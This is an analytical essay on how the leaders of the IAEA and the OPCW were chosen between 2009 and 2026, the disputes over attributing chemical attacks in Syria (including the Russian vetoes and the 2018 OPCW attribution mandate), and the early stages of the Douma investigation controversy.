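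## How heads of verification bodies were chosen, 2009–2026

ElBaradei decided to leave the IAEA when his third term ended in November 2009. The United States had tried to replace him in 2005 without a rival candidate, but this time it had one it liked, Japan's ambassador Yukiya Amano. A government that helps choose a head who already agrees with it may never need to threaten that person's job or budget. The evidence on Amano is unusually good because WikiLeaks later released cables in which American diplomats in Vienna counted his votes and reported what he told them.

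### Amano's one-vote victory

Amano's first opponent was Abdul Samad Minty of South Africa. The contest largely divided Western states from developing countries, according to Arms Control Today's *Five Candidates Vie for Top IAEA Post*, and China and Russia also saw Amano as too close to the United States. According to a US State Department cable (2009), Switzerland's ambassador thought the candidates differed over how political the IAEA should be, with Amano stressing technical work and Minty seeing himself as an activist who would build bridges.

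The Board voted in secret on 26 and 27 March. Japan had pledges from about 24 of the 35 members, but Amano was not optimistic, because similar pledges had brought him only 20 or 21 votes on the first day. He concluded that "some are lying", according to the US State Department's *IAEA/DG* (2009), a cable of 27 March. Japan's prime minister phoned President Lula of Brazil to ask for an abstention, but was unsuccessful. In a yes-or-no ballot, 22 members supported Amano, 12 opposed him and one abstained. Because the abstention did not count, he needed 23 votes. Minty received 15 votes for and 19 against, and the Board's chair called for new nominations.

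Japan again nominated Amano and South Africa Minty, while Spain, Slovenia and Belgium added candidates. In a straw poll on 9 June, Amano received 20 votes, Minty 11, Luis Echávarri of Spain four, and the other two candidates none (IAEA, 2009). At the formal vote on 2 July, the Board eliminated Echávarri first. Amano then led Minty by 23 to 12 in three successive ballots, one vote short of winning each time (World Nuclear News, *Amano in the frame for IAEA leadership*, 2009). The last ballot was again a yes-or-no vote. One of Minty's supporters abstained, which reduced the number of votes Amano needed from 24 to 23, and he received 23.

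The Americans believed Russia had supported Echávarri and then switched to Minty to block Amano, according to the US State Department's *IAEA/DG Race* (2009). They first suspected India had provided the decisive abstention. A week later, at a congratulatory lunch hosted by the Americans, Amano credited Argentina instead and said American influence on its government had been crucial. He also thanked Australia and France. Amano had reason to flatter his hosts, but Japan's foreign minister had also thanked the US Secretary of State for the abstention. If Amano was right, the United States decided the contest by persuading Argentina to abstain.

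### What Amano told the Americans

The US State Department's cable about that lunch, *IAEA/DG* (2009), dated 10 July, describes a "very high degree of convergence" between Amano's priorities and American ones. Amano advised the United States to keep its deputy's post at the agency. He also said that Tariq Rauf, an adviser the Americans disliked, "was out", and that he wanted a replacement whose thinking was closer to his own. The diplomats saw the months before Amano took office as a chance to shape his views.

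The best-known passage is in the US State Department's *IAEA* (2009), a cable of 16 October. It reports that Amano told the ambassador several times that he would have to make concessions to developing countries, which expected him to be fair-minded and independent. But according to the cable, he was "solidly in the U.S. court on every key strategic decision", including senior appointments and Iran's alleged nuclear weapons programme. He told another American official that "if you are determined, the U.S. can do anything!", and cited his own election as an example.

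The phrase about the American court is the ambassador's paraphrase, and diplomats like to report that their candidate is loyal. John Large, a nuclear consultant, said in The Christian Science Monitor's *WikiLeaks cable portrays IAEA chief as 'in US court' on Iran* that Amano might have told France, Russia and China the same thing. Both conversations took place before Amano took office, and neither cable records an American request about the content of a report. The cables are good evidence that Amano wanted Washington to regard him as an ally, but they do not show that he changed a finding to please it.

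Amano told the Americans that the IAEA was a neutral party to its safeguards agreement with Iran and should not act as an intermediary, as it had under ElBaradei. John Carlson, the Australian safeguards official, had asked for much the same in 2005. This is a defensible view of an inspector's job, whether or not Washington shares it. In the US State Department's *New nuclear chief a 'once-a-decade' chance to shake up UN bureacracy* (2009), American diplomats predicted that Amano would apply "less of a political filter" to investigations and leave more to the head of the safeguards department. On this point the Americans wanted inspectors to have more freedom, presumably because they expected the results to be favorable to them.

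In his first report on Iran, in February 2010, Amano said the IAEA feared Iran might then be working on a nuclear-armed missile, according to Gulf News' *Disclosure puts IAEA head and Iran on collision path*. Iran accused him of bias. Fox News' *UN nuke chief attacks Iran's lack of cooperation* reported that when the October cable became public later that year, he declined to discuss it and said his work on Iran was factual and objective. Large thought a head could hardly slant technical inspections, because too many people check them. That is persuasive about measurements, but less so about the decision to voice a suspicion in a report, where a head has more discretion.

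Critics still doubted Amano's independence. The New Statesman (2011) called him less independent-minded than ElBaradei, and the Institute for Policy Studies, a left-wing American think tank, wrote that the cables confirmed suspicions about him "almost too perfectly". Both relied heavily on what he had reportedly said before taking office, which is weaker evidence of bias than an error in one of his reports would be. But even if his reports were sound, the cable did harm by giving Iran an excuse to dismiss them.

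Amano had also promised during his campaign not to seek a third term, and repeated the promise to the Americans in July 2009. The Board reappointed him in 2013 and 2017, according to HSToday's *IAEA Appoints New Director General* (2019).

### Grossi's four ballots

Amano died in office in July 2019. Four candidates stood to succeed him: Rafael Grossi of Argentina, a former aide to Amano; Cornel Feruță of Romania, the agency's acting head; Lassina Zerbo of Burkina Faso, head of the nuclear test-ban organisation; and Marta Žiaková, Slovakia's nuclear regulator. Žiaková won no votes in a straw poll and withdrew. The IAEA published the vote totals for the other three.

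| October 2019 | Grossi | Feruță | Zerbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straw poll | 15 | 14 | 4 |
| First ballot | 15 | 14 | 5 |
| Second ballot | 16 | 17 | Eliminated |
| Third ballot, 28 October | 20 | 14 | |
| Fourth ballot, 29 October | 24 | 10 | |

Grossi had early support from the United States and Brazil, according to The Jerusalem Post's *UN nuclear watchdog picks Argentina's Grossi as next chief*. Even so, he started with 15 votes and was behind after the second ballot. He then gained eight votes in two ballots, but voting was secret, so it is unclear who switched or why. The candidates differed little in public, although Webb and Kimball (2019), in *Argentine Selected to Lead IAEA*, noted that only Grossi stressed the need to reform the agency's bureaucracy. The Board later appointed him by acclamation, which hid the fact that more than half its members had at one stage not voted for him.

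### Straw polls at the OPCW

The OPCW's Executive Council tries to avoid formal ballots on candidates. In 2017 its chairman planned to use consultations, straw polls and "confessional meetings", according to Arms Control Today's *Seven Vie for OPCW Director-General*. Governments then withdraw candidates who do badly, until one remains.

American cables describe how this worked in 2009, when seven candidates stood. In each poll, Council members named their first, second and third choices, and any candidate a member left out received a "no vote". In the fourth poll, on 14 October, Ahmet Üzümcü of Turkey received none, while John Freeman of Britain and the German and Algerian candidates each received 12 or more, according to a cable published by Scoop. Twelve opponents would not have been enough to stop a candidate in a formal vote. But because Üzümcü was acceptable to everyone, the others had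 little reason to continue, and the Council agreed on him by consensus.

Fernando Arias of Spain won in a similar way in 2017. His six rivals came from South Korea, Hungary, Denmark, Lithuania, Burkina Faso and Iran, according to The Diplomat's *Fernando Arias dirigirá la Organización para la Prohibición de Armas Químicas* (2017). They included Kim Won-soo, a former UN disarmament chief, and Tibor Tóth, who had run the test-ban organisation. Arias won three successive votes by growing margins, according to *OPCW elects new Director-General*, an announcement by ICCA, the chemical industry's international association. Only he and the Lithuanian candidate were left by 7 October, Sanders-Zakre reported in *OPCW Council Selects New Leader* (2017), and the Council chose Arias five days later.

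The 2025 contest was longer. Eleven candidates stood, and the Council needed ten rounds of straw polls to choose Sabrina Dallafior of Switzerland, according to the German Permanent Representation to the OPCW (2025), whose ambassador chaired the process. Estonia did not withdraw its candidate, Tiina Intelmann, until the second day of the Council's October session (OPCW, *Withdrawal by the Permanent Representation of the Republic of Estonia*, 2025). Seven weeks later, the Conference appointed Dallafior without objection.

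### How a large state can block a candidate

The two-thirds rules make it much easier to block a candidate than to elect one. Minty could not win in March 2009, but his 12 supporters were enough to block Amano. A large state can assemble a blocking group more easily than a small one because it has more to offer and to withhold.

At the OPCW, 14 of the Council's 41 members can block a recommendation by refusing to support it. In practice a determined major power may need fewer allies than that, because a chairman who wants consensus will look for a candidate whom nobody rejects, and will probably drop one whom a major power firmly opposes long before a vote.

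This favours diplomats with few enemies. An official who has already run an inspectorate and reported something awkward has probably made enemies. Russia, China and France, for example, rejected Rolf Ekeus as chief inspector for Iraq in 2000. Tóth and Zerbo also lost despite having run a verification body, but there is no evidence that their record there was the reason.

A candidate who offends nobody during the selection can still be outspoken afterwards. After her appointment, Dallafior called investigating all credible allegations of chemical weapons use "non-negotiable" (Kimball, 2026, *OPCW Names New Director-General*), and she later complained bluntly to staff about the OPCW's "largest payer". Amano fits this pattern less well. His opponents called him colourless, according to Damianova's *Nuclear watchdog elects Japanese diplomat as its leader*, but 11 members still voted against him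 when he won.

Great powers have often failed to get what they wanted. Russia voted tactically against Amano, but he was elected. Britain could not get Freeman chosen to head the OPCW, although the US State Department (2009) had told its delegation to keep him, the German candidate and Üzümcü in the running. Arias later served a second term there even though Russia's ambassador had complained that Arias was the only candidate and that nobody had formally opened a competition (Interfax, *No competition in OPCW director general election campaign*).

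Russia was in a weaker position by 2025 because it had lost its seat on the Executive Council. In one attempt to return, it won 56 votes, against 128 for the Czech Republic and 86 for North Macedonia, according to Babel's *Russia was again not accepted into the Executive Council*. It could still have objected to Dallafior in the Conference but did not.

The American record since 2009 looks better, as Amano, Üzümcü and Grossi all won with US support. But some of this success came from backing a likely winner. Washington authorised its delegation to support Üzümcü once he "clearly is acceptable to all delegations" (US State Department, *CWC*, 2009). Published accounts of the 2017 and 2025 contests do not show whom Washington, Moscow or Beijing preferred. China's preferences are the hardest to trace. Before the March 2009 vote, the US State Department (2009) could only list China among the members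 that might be undecided.

### Nationality and the deputies' posts

Sterling Cole, the IAEA's first head, is the only citizen of a permanent member of the UN Security Council to have led the IAEA or the OPCW. Two Swedes succeeded him, followed by heads from Egypt, Japan and Argentina. The OPCW's heads have come from Brazil, Argentina, Turkey, Spain and Switzerland. No rule excludes nationals of the permanent members, as Freeman's candidacy showed, but they are at a disadvantage if other governments worry about giving one of the five too much control.

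Regional rotation is a weaker custom. In March 2009 American diplomats thought a strong Latin American candidate could claim the IAEA post because nobody from the region had held it, but the Board chose the agency's first Asian head and appointed a Latin American ten years later. At the OPCW, the last three heads come from countries in the group of Western European and other states, and no African, Asian or Eastern European has held the job.

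Large states have a firmer hold on the posts just below the top. The IAEA's Director General makes the final decision on appointments, but by 2009 there were strong expectations about who would get several of the six deputy posts. Amano's mission called the management post the "American seat". Russia insisted on keeping the nuclear energy post, and Amano planned to appoint another Russian. Grossi also chose a Russian deputy in 2026. China was interested in the technical cooperation post, which developing countries traditionally held.

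By tradition, the deputy for safeguards, who runs the inspections, does not come from one of the five recognised nuclear-weapon states, which are also the Security Council's permanent members. This is probably the most useful of these customs for independence, because it keeps their nationals out of the post with the most direct influence on findings. Governments can still lobby for a sympathetic candidate from elsewhere. In 2009 the American mission wanted the Finnish incumbent, Olli Heinonen, to stay, and recommended that officials keep any discussion of his successor within the US government.

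The management deputy was the IAEA's second-in-command, oversaw its budget and usually stood in when ElBaradei travelled. David Waller, an American, had held the post since 1993, and Amano warned the Americans that if they gave it up they could "never" expect to get it back. US diplomats valued Waller's insight into how the agency worked, but complained that he had not always influenced programmes and staffing as Washington had hoped.

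## The fight over who may name the users of chemical weapons, 2015–2026

During the Syrian civil war, governments argued for years over attribution, or naming those who used chemical weapons. The UN Security Council created a body to do this in 2015, but Russia, Syria's ally, used its veto to shut the body down two years later. In 2018 a large majority of voting states gave the task to the OPCW, where no state has a veto.

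### Half an investigation

The OPCW's Fact-Finding Mission had been looking into suspected chemical attacks in Syria since 2014. It could report that somebody had used a chemical weapon, but not who. The Director-General had agreed the Mission's terms of reference with the Syrian government, itself a suspect, and those terms did not include attribution. A draft UN Security Council resolution (2017) repeated that the Mission had no mandate to assign responsibility.

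The Mission reported on an attack at Ltamenah on 30 March 2017. Samples from the site contained sarin, a nerve agent. Casualties had symptoms that fitted sarin, and pieces of a munition looked like parts of a chemical weapon. The Mission concluded that somebody had more than likely used sarin there, but it could not go on to name who.

To fill the gap, the Security Council voted unanimously in 2015 to set up the OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism, according to UN News' *Security Council fails to extend mandate of panel*. France's ambassador later credited the idea jointly to Russia and the United States. An independent panel of three led the Mechanism, according to al-bab's *Chemical weapons in Syria* (2017), a transcript of a press conference by the Mechanism's head, the Guatemalan diplomat Edmond Mulet.

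The Mechanism took up a case only after the Fact-Finding Mission had determined that a chemical attack had occurred. It then tried to identify the perpetrators, organisers and sponsors "to the greatest extent feasible". It could not compel witnesses or demand documents. Its mandate also needed regular renewal. When the Council was late in renewing it in 2016, many experienced staff left and the Mechanism lost nearly six months of work.

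### Who the Mechanism blamed

In two reports in 2016, the Mechanism held the Syrian armed forces responsible for three attacks in 2014 and 2015. It also found that Islamic State had used chemical weapons at Marea on 21 August 2015. The Council could not agree on any penalty. Russia still voted to renew the mandate later that year, so it did not turn against the Mechanism immediately after the findings against its ally, Syria.

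The OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism's *Seventh Report*, of October 2017, covered two more attacks. One was at Umm Hawsh in September 2016, where a mortar shell hit a house and exposed two women to sulphur mustard. The shells had come from the east or south-east, where Islamic State had its positions, and the Mechanism attributed the attack to the group.

The other attack killed about 100 people at Khan Shaykhun on the morning of 4 April 2017, and another 200 survived acute exposure to sarin. Three days later the United States attacked the Syrian air base at Shayrat. So when the Mechanism investigated, one permanent member of the Security Council had already used force based on its own conclusion.

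Mulet explained the evidence on 7 November, according to the record of the UN Security Council's *8090th meeting* (2017). His staff had interviewed over 30 witnesses, in addition to those the Fact-Finding Mission had spoken to, and reviewed 2,247 photographs and 1,284 video files. They considered eight explanations, including that somebody had staged the attack to incriminate the government. They blamed the Syrian government for these reasons:

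- Syrian aircraft were close to the town between 6.30 and 7 a.m., partly according to information from the government itself. Two videos from that half hour showed explosions, and forensic analysts could hear aircraft on them.
- Satellite images showed that the crater containing the sarin had appeared that day. Outside experts thought a bomb dropped from the air had most likely made it. A homemade device would have needed about 10 kilograms of TNT to leave a crater that size, and would have done much more damage nearby.
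- The sarin contained unusual impurities. Laboratories found the same ones in DF, a chemical used to make sarin, which the OPCW had sampled from Syria's declared stockpile in 2014.

Mulet also said that the Mechanism could not establish with certainty whether the aircraft had taken off from Shayrat or what type it was, and that it had not identified anyone who gave or carried out an order.

### The vetoes

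The Mechanism's mandate was due to end on 17 November 2017. The United States proposed extending it by a year and put its draft to a vote on 24 October, two days before the report on Khan Shaykhun came out. Russia first proposed adjourning until 7 November so that members could read the report. That motion failed by four votes to eight, with three abstentions, and Russia then vetoed the draft, the UN reported.

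| Date in 2017 | Proposal | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 October | American draft, one year | 11 | Russia, Bolivia | China, Kazakhstan |
| 16 November | American draft, one year | 11 | Russia, Bolivia | China, Egypt |
| 16 November | Russian draft, one year | Fewer than the nine required | | |
| 17 November | Japanese draft, 30 days | 12 | Russia, Bolivia | China |

Russia's ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, said that renewing the mandate before discussing the report put the cart before the horse. His British colleague, Matthew Rycroft, answered that Russia was making the Mechanism's survival depend on its findings. Rycroft's point applies to any inspectorate with a short mandate. If governments vote on renewal just after an important report, the investigators know while writing it that an unwelcome conclusion could close their office. ElBaradei was in a similar position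 when he reported on Iran while the Board was deciding on his third term.

Nebenzia's position wasn't unreasonable in itself, since members may want to see how a body works before they extend its mandate. Bolivia and China said the Council should have allowed more time for consultation. But Russia also vetoed the American and Japanese drafts in mid-November, about three weeks after the report came out. By 16 November, Russia had blocked action on Syria ten times, according to UN News' *Security Council again fails to extend panel investigating use of chemical weapons*.

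Russia had also drafted a resolution to extend the Mechanism. According to Security Council Report's *S/2017/968*, Bolivia put the Russian draft to a vote, and it failed without a veto being needed. The American ambassador, Nikki Haley, had said she could accept Russian wording on terrorism, access to sites and standards of evidence, but not language that protected Syria from investigation or from the Mechanism's existing findings.

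Japan then proposed a compromise that would have extended the Mechanism for 30 days while the Secretary-General suggested improvements to its structure and methods. Russia vetoed the draft hours before the mandate expired (UN, 2017). Nebenzia said he had warned the Council that he could not support a brief technical extension, and that any renewal must correct the Mechanism's "fundamental flaws". Sweden had told the Council in October that 60 cases of alleged use still needed investigation.

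Russia only had to prevent a renewal, and its Security Council veto let it do so despite 12 votes in favour. No government dismissed Mulet or changed his report.

### Russia's objections to the evidence

Russia's deputy ambassador, Vladimir Safronkov, gave a long, detailed critique of the report on 7 November. His most obvious objection was that neither the Fact-Finding Mission nor the Mechanism had been to Khan Shaykhun. He said no court would accept an investigation whose investigators had not visited the crime scene. Mulet replied that an armed group linked to terrorism controlled the town, and that the UN's security department had warned of shelling and air strikes. Safronkov said the same department had already arranged access with the groups in control. Mulet said the department had advised that some risk would remain whatever the groups agreed to. He conceded that a visit might have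 been valuable but thought he had enough evidence without one.

A second objection concerned the chain of custody, the record of who has held a piece of evidence since its collection. The Mission had received samples in a neighbouring country from opposition sources and groups such as the White Helmets, a rescue organisation that Russia accused of links to terrorists. Safronkov said nobody could be sure the samples came from Khan Shaykhun. However, the Syrian government had also handed over samples, and laboratories found the same telltale impurities in both sets. Without the government's samples, the uncertain origin of the others would have been a serious weakness.

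Safronkov then suggested that somebody might have copied the Syrian recipe to incriminate the Syrian government. Mulet had already said that the mixture of impurities would be very hard to reproduce, even for someone who knew its composition, and that the production process suggested a chemical plant. Forgery is possible, but the forger would have needed good equipment and detailed knowledge of Syria's stockpile.

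Russia's objection about the air base was stronger. The Mechanism's team visited Shayrat in October 2017 but did not test for sarin, although according to Safronkov it had the equipment and staff to do so. Mulet said that the base covers about 10 square kilometres and that traces of a single bomb would be almost impossible to find without knowing where to look. Finding no sarin would therefore have proved little, but testing seems to have had little downside, and a positive sample would have been valuable.

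Hospital records were also a problem for the Mechanism, because they showed 57 of 247 patients arriving before the attack. Safronkov thought that was too many to blame on careless paperwork, and Kazakhstan raised the same issue. Mulet said the report described such irregularities in detail and that they did not change the panel's assessment. Safronkov also presented Russian calculations that an Su-22, a Soviet-designed bomber, could not have hit the town from its recorded flight path. That was a reasonable challenge to the radar evidence, but the Mechanism had not claimed to know which type of aircraft dropped the bomb.

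Safronkov also complained that the report was full of words like "probably" and "most likely". Syria's representative counted 32 uses of "likely" and "unlikely", according to the UN's *Government, 'Islamic State' Known to Have Used Gas in Syria*. Safronkov said that Blix and ElBaradei had worked from verifiable facts and would never have dared to rely on such assumptions. But ElBaradei had concluded only that Iraq's aluminium tubes were probably not for centrifuges. If investigators may report only what is certain, they will seldom be able to name who used chemical weapons.

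Other members had doubts too. Ethiopia said that, according to the report itself, the sarin needed further study, and it found it hard to see how the panel could be so confident. Kazakhstan was not convinced by the evidence about Syrian aircraft. Yet both wanted the Mechanism to continue, because the obvious way to fix an incomplete investigation is to investigate further. Russia's objections would have been good reasons to change the Mechanism's methods, but its vetoes left nobody with a mandate to apply better ones.

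### From the Security Council to The Hague

In May 2018, 11 states, including the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan, asked for a special session of the OPCW's Conference. Relations with Russia were already very bad. In March a nerve agent had poisoned people in the English city of Salisbury, and Britain blamed Moscow. On 13 April Dutch intelligence caught Russian military intelligence officers near the OPCW's headquarters with equipment for hacking its wireless network. The Dutch escorted them out of the country the same day, as McLeish (2019) recounted for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI.

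Britain proposed that the secretariat identify those responsible for chemical attacks, and 30 other states co-sponsored the draft. Russia's partners offered five amendments, none of which won more than 23 votes, according to the OPCW's *Report of the Fourth Special Session of the Conference* (2018). On 27 June the Conference adopted the British draft by 82 votes to 24, with 26 abstentions. The opponents included Russia, China, Iran and Syria, but also India, South Africa and the Philippines.

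Britain's proposal needed a two-thirds majority (al-bab, *Ban on chemical weapons is reinforced by today's crucial vote*, 2018). Abstentions did not count, so it needed 71 of the 106 votes cast, and it got 82. If abstentions had counted, it would have needed 88 and failed. To block it, the opponents would have had to win over 18 of the 26 abstainers, for a total of 42 votes, whereas Russia had been able to block decisions in the Security Council with its own vote alone.

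China also voted differently in New York and The Hague. In New York, it abstained on all three drafts that Russia vetoed, which made no difference to the result because Russia's vote was enough to defeat them. In The Hague, where every no vote counted, it voted against the British draft.

The OPCW's 2018 decision, *Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use*, treats Syria differently from other countries. In Syria, the secretariat must identify the perpetrators of any chemical attack that the Fact-Finding Mission has found happened or probably happened, unless the Mechanism had already reported on it. It does not need Syria's consent. Elsewhere, the Director-General "can" provide experts to help identify those responsible, but only if a state investigating a possible attack on its own territory asks for help.

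The Director-General had 30 days to report on the first steps. Fernando Arias took office on 25 July and reported two days later, in the OPCW's *Initial Implementation of Decision C-SS-4/DEC.3* (2018).

### Did the Convention allow it?

Russia argued that the members had no right to adopt the decision. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Russia's Position on Entrusting the OPCW with Attributive Functions* (2018) made two legal points. First, the Chemical Weapons Convention gives no organ of the OPCW a mandate to attribute responsibility, so the members would have to amend it. Second, only the Security Council can take coercive measures against states, and attribution is a major part of that power. Iran agreed that the Convention gave the secretariat neither a right nor a duty to name those responsible. Opponents of the decision generally thought it required an amendment. China had proposed a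 rival draft with Russia but withdrew it.

The supporters relied first on the Conference's general power to decide any matter related to the Convention. The United States had used the same power in 2002 to dismiss Bustani. Russia and China voted against both decisions, and the Convention's text mentions neither dismissing a head nor attribution. A broad reading of the clause made the Director-General easier to remove in 2002 and gave the secretariat more to investigate in 2018. A government that welcomes one of these results has to explain why the other was unlawful. The tribunal that ruled for Bustani offers one possible answer. It limited the Conference's power in order to protect the secretariat's independence, which the 2018 decision did not reduce.

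The 2018 decision also cites a more specific rule in the Convention's annex on verification, which requires inspectors investigating an alleged attack to report any information they come across that might identify the origin of the weapons. The decision borrows this language, telling the secretariat to identify perpetrators by reporting everything "potentially relevant to the origin" of the weapons. This is the strongest part of the supporters' case, because it shows that under the Convention, inspectors were never meant to keep silent about where a weapon came from. But passing on a clue about origin is less than setting up a permanent team to name culprits, and Russia could fairly say that governments had not agreed to such a team when they joined.

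Russia's second point is weaker. Naming a perpetrator may lead to sanctions, but it states a fact and does not itself punish anyone. The decision left the response to governments, and the secretariat must submit its reports to the Executive Council and the UN Secretary-General. If attribution were itself coercive, the Security Council could hardly have given the job to independent investigators in 2015.

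Requiring an amendment would also have restored the veto, because under the Convention an amendment fails if even one member votes against it at the amendment conference. Either Russia or Syria, the main suspect, could have blocked it. This explains why the supporters would not consider an amendment, though it does not make the legal argument wrong.

### What the change cost

The mandate survived because its supporters moved it to a body without a veto, but they lost the agreement of Russia, China and about twenty other states, which soon began to contest routine business. In October 2018 the OPCW's draft budget for 2019, which included money for attribution, won 27 votes in the Executive Council, one short of the 28 it needed. Five members voted against it and eight abstained. The Conference passed the budget the next month by 99 votes to 27, after defeating several Iranian and Russian amendments.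 It also rejected, by 82 votes to 30, a Russian and Chinese proposal for a working group to review how the secretariat would carry out the decision on attribution.

A conference to review the Convention then ended without an agreed report. France read a declaration on behalf of 57 states, and Russia read another on behalf of 26. McLeish described a third group that kept quiet, either because it had no strong views on attribution or saw no way to reconcile the other two. Malaysia's ambassador called the new mandate a "rushed job".

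The 2018 decision is only partly to blame for this. The members had already split over Syria, Salisbury and the hacking attempt, and consensus in the Security Council had not produced any penalty for the attacks that the Mechanism attributed in 2016. A mandate that everyone supports is of little use if one member can cancel it after an unwelcome finding. But agreement does help inspectors, because states that regard a mandate as illegitimate have a reason to reject every finding made under it, however good the evidence.

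Consensus did return on some matters. In late 2026 the Executive Council agreed unanimously on a revised budget and approved by consensus a plan to improve the analysis of biological toxins. The UK government's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties* presented both as proof that members could still act together. Russia had lost its seat on the Council by 2025, which may have made agreement easier.

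### The Investigation and Identification Team

The secretariat gave the Syrian cases to a new Investigation and Identification Team. Like the Mechanism, the Team cannot convict anyone. It reports what happened and who was responsible when it has "reasonable grounds to believe" its conclusions, meaning that the evidence is reliable enough for a reasonable and careful person to reach them. This standard requires more than suspicion but less than the proof beyond reasonable doubt needed for a criminal conviction. The secretariat must also preserve its evidence and share it with a UN body that collects material for future trials.

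The Team's first four reports were on these attacks:

| Report | Attack | Chemical | Responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | Ltamenah, 24, 25 and 30 March 2017 | Sarin and chlorine | Syrian air force |
| April 2021 | Saraqib, 4 February 2018 | Chlorine | Syrian air force |
| January 2023 | Douma, 7 April 2018 | Chlorine | Syrian air force |
| February 2024 | Marea, 1 September 2015 | Sulphur mustard | Islamic State |

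The 2018 decision had listed the attacks at Ltamenah and Saraqib as the two cases still lacking a named perpetrator. Douma became the most disputed case because former OPCW inspectors challenged the secretariat's finding that a chemical attack had taken place.

The first report had consequences that the Mechanism's reports never had. The Executive Council voted to condemn Syria's use of chemical weapons at Ltamenah, according to HSToday. It reasoned that if Syria had used such weapons in 2017, it must have failed to declare and destroy all of them as promised. This decision led to the suspension of Syria's voting rights in 2021, a penalty no member had received before, AP reported. Although the penalty was mild for gassing civilians, Russia could not prevent it.

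### Syria opens its sites

Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, and its successor invited the inspectors in. Syria had declared 26 sites connected with chemical weapons. A year after Assad's fall, the secretariat had information on more than 100 others and planned to visit them all, according to the UN's *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria's Chemical Weapons*. Syria's representative said that inspectors had already visited 23 sites with unrestricted access.

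In May 2026 the OPCW announced that dozens of undeclared chemical bombs and rockets had been found at newly opened sites in Syria. In August inspectors watched 42 aerial bombs being destroyed, the first verified destruction of declared chemical weapons there since 2014. In early November they identified what was probably equipment for making or using such weapons. Asharq Al-Awsat (2026) reported that Sabrina Dallafior, the new Director-General, described this work to the Conference that month, and that a Syrian minister said Damascus had handed over more than 100,000 pages of documents.

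On 9 July 2026, the Executive Council restored Syria's voting rights and approved plans to destroy some of the newly declared material at Al Qutayfah, north of Damascus, including ingredients for a nerve agent.

These discoveries weaken Russia's earlier position. Safronkov spoke in 2017 of "imaginary chemical weapons in Damascus", but the OPCW's members were right to insist that Syria must be hiding some. The finds alone do not confirm the Team's attributions, though, because a hidden bomb does not show who attacked a particular town. The documents and witnesses could confirm the attributions or reveal mistakes. Investigators will have to treat them with some care, since the new government has its own reasons for wanting Assad's forces to look guilty.

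Russia has not accepted the new evidence. At the Security Council meeting a year after Assad's fall, its representative accused the OPCW of fabricating evidence and using "mock witnesses". Sada El-Balad reported that in June 2026, after the discoveries, Nebenzia called for objective checks and warned against accusing anyone before technical verification was complete. At the earlier meeting, China said only that investigations must follow proper procedures and rest on solid evidence.

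### Ukraine's request for a name

The next dispute concerns Russia itself. Ukraine says Russian forces have used toxic chemicals more than 11,000 times since the 2022 invasion. By December 2025 the secretariat had confirmed CS, a tear gas, in samples from several incidents in Ukraine, according to the UK government's *Statement to the 30th Session of the Conference of States Parties*. The Convention allows police to use tear gas against rioters but forbids its use as a method of warfare.

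In November 2026 Ukraine published a national report concluding that Russia was using such agents on the battlefield. Britain told the Conference that the secretariat had found that the report's methods met its standards, and that the OPCW must next identify those responsible. British diplomats have also said that Russia probably killed the opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a toxin. The UK government's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council* said the planned laboratories for biological toxins would help with attribution in such cases.

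Russia's representative, Vladimir Tarabrin, called the accusations "absolutely groundless and unsubstantiated", TASS reported. He accused Ukraine of breaking the Convention by using the choking agent chloropicrin and other chemicals. Russia had asked the secretariat in July 2025 for technical help in investigating chemical attacks in the war zone. Each side can therefore claim to want an investigation into the other's conduct.

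The 2018 decision gives Ukraine less than it gave the investigators in Syria. Ukraine may ask for experts to help its own inquiry find the perpetrators, but the decision does not order the secretariat to conduct one itself. Britain has appealed to the other members for support, which suggests that it wants at least their political backing and perhaps a new vote. Under the existing text, the Director-General "can" help but does not have to, so Dallafior would have to choose whether to send experts who might name Russia, a permanent member of the Security Council. Russia cannot veto her choice, but she would be making it while her organisation is pausing operations for lack of money.

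## The dispute over the OPCW's Douma investigation, 2018–2026

In April 2018 Douma was one of the last towns near Damascus held by Syrian rebels. On the evening of 7 April, while government forces were attacking the town, 43 people died in an apartment block. The OPCW's Fact-Finding Mission concluded in March 2019 that there had been a chemical attack, probably with chlorine. In January 2023 its Investigation and Identification Team blamed the Syrian air force. Two OPCW inspectors, Ian Henderson and Brendan Whelan, said the organisation had left out contrary evidence. Governments had often disputed the OPCW's findings on Syria, but these objections came from its own staff.

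### The first reports and the first denials

The symptoms puzzled people from the start. The Syrian American Medical Society, a relief group, said that more than 500 patients had reached medical centres with breathing trouble, burned corneas, foaming at the mouth and a smell like chlorine, but it thought something like sarin had most likely killed those found dead. The Intercept (2019) reported that a local doctor also said the symptoms did not resemble those of chlorine.

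The United States, Britain and France bombed Syria later that month, before the inspectors had investigated the site. All three had therefore publicly committed themselves to the view that the Syrian government had carried out a chemical attack.

Russia and Syria committed themselves to the opposite position. At a press conference in The Hague on 26 April, they presented Syrians who had appeared in a video of victims receiving treatment and who now said that there had been no attack (The Intercept, *Russia Brings Syrians to The Hague to Make Underwhelming Case Chemical Attack*, 2018). One was an 11-year-old boy, Hassan Diab. Three days earlier, Mackey (2018) had reported in *Russian TV Interview With Syrian Boy Was Secretly Conducted at Army Facility* that a Russian correspondent had interviewed the boy at a Syrian army facility that Russian military advisers often visited, and had hidden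 the location.

### Chlorine, two cylinders and a helicopter

The use of chlorine is harder to prove than the use of sarin. Chlorine is common in the environment, so a laboratory may be unable to tell whether a trace of it comes from an attack, as New Lines Magazine explains. Investigators have to rely more on witnesses, symptoms and the remains of munitions.

The Mission found no nerve agent in its samples from Douma, which ruled out the early suspicion of sarin. It did find chlorinated organic compounds, which can form when chlorine gas reacts with materials such as wood. One yellow gas cylinder lay on a balcony, where it had apparently punched a hole into the room below. A second lay on a bed, apparently after crashing through the roof and bouncing off the floor. Outside specialists in engineering, ballistics and metallurgy modelled the impacts for the Mission and thought the damage was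 consistent with falling cylinders.

The Mission concluded that there were "reasonable grounds" to believe that a toxic chemical had been used as a weapon, and that the chemical was "likely molecular chlorine" (chlorine gas).

The Team's 2023 report went further, saying that at least one Syrian air force Mi-8/17 helicopter, controlled by a government unit called the Tiger Forces, had flown from Dumayr air base. The helicopter had dropped two cylinders, which hit two residential buildings in the town centre, according to The World's *Survivors of Assad regime's chemical attacks are demanding justice — and support* (2025). The Team combined the samples and witness statements with computer models of how the cylinders fell and the gas spread.

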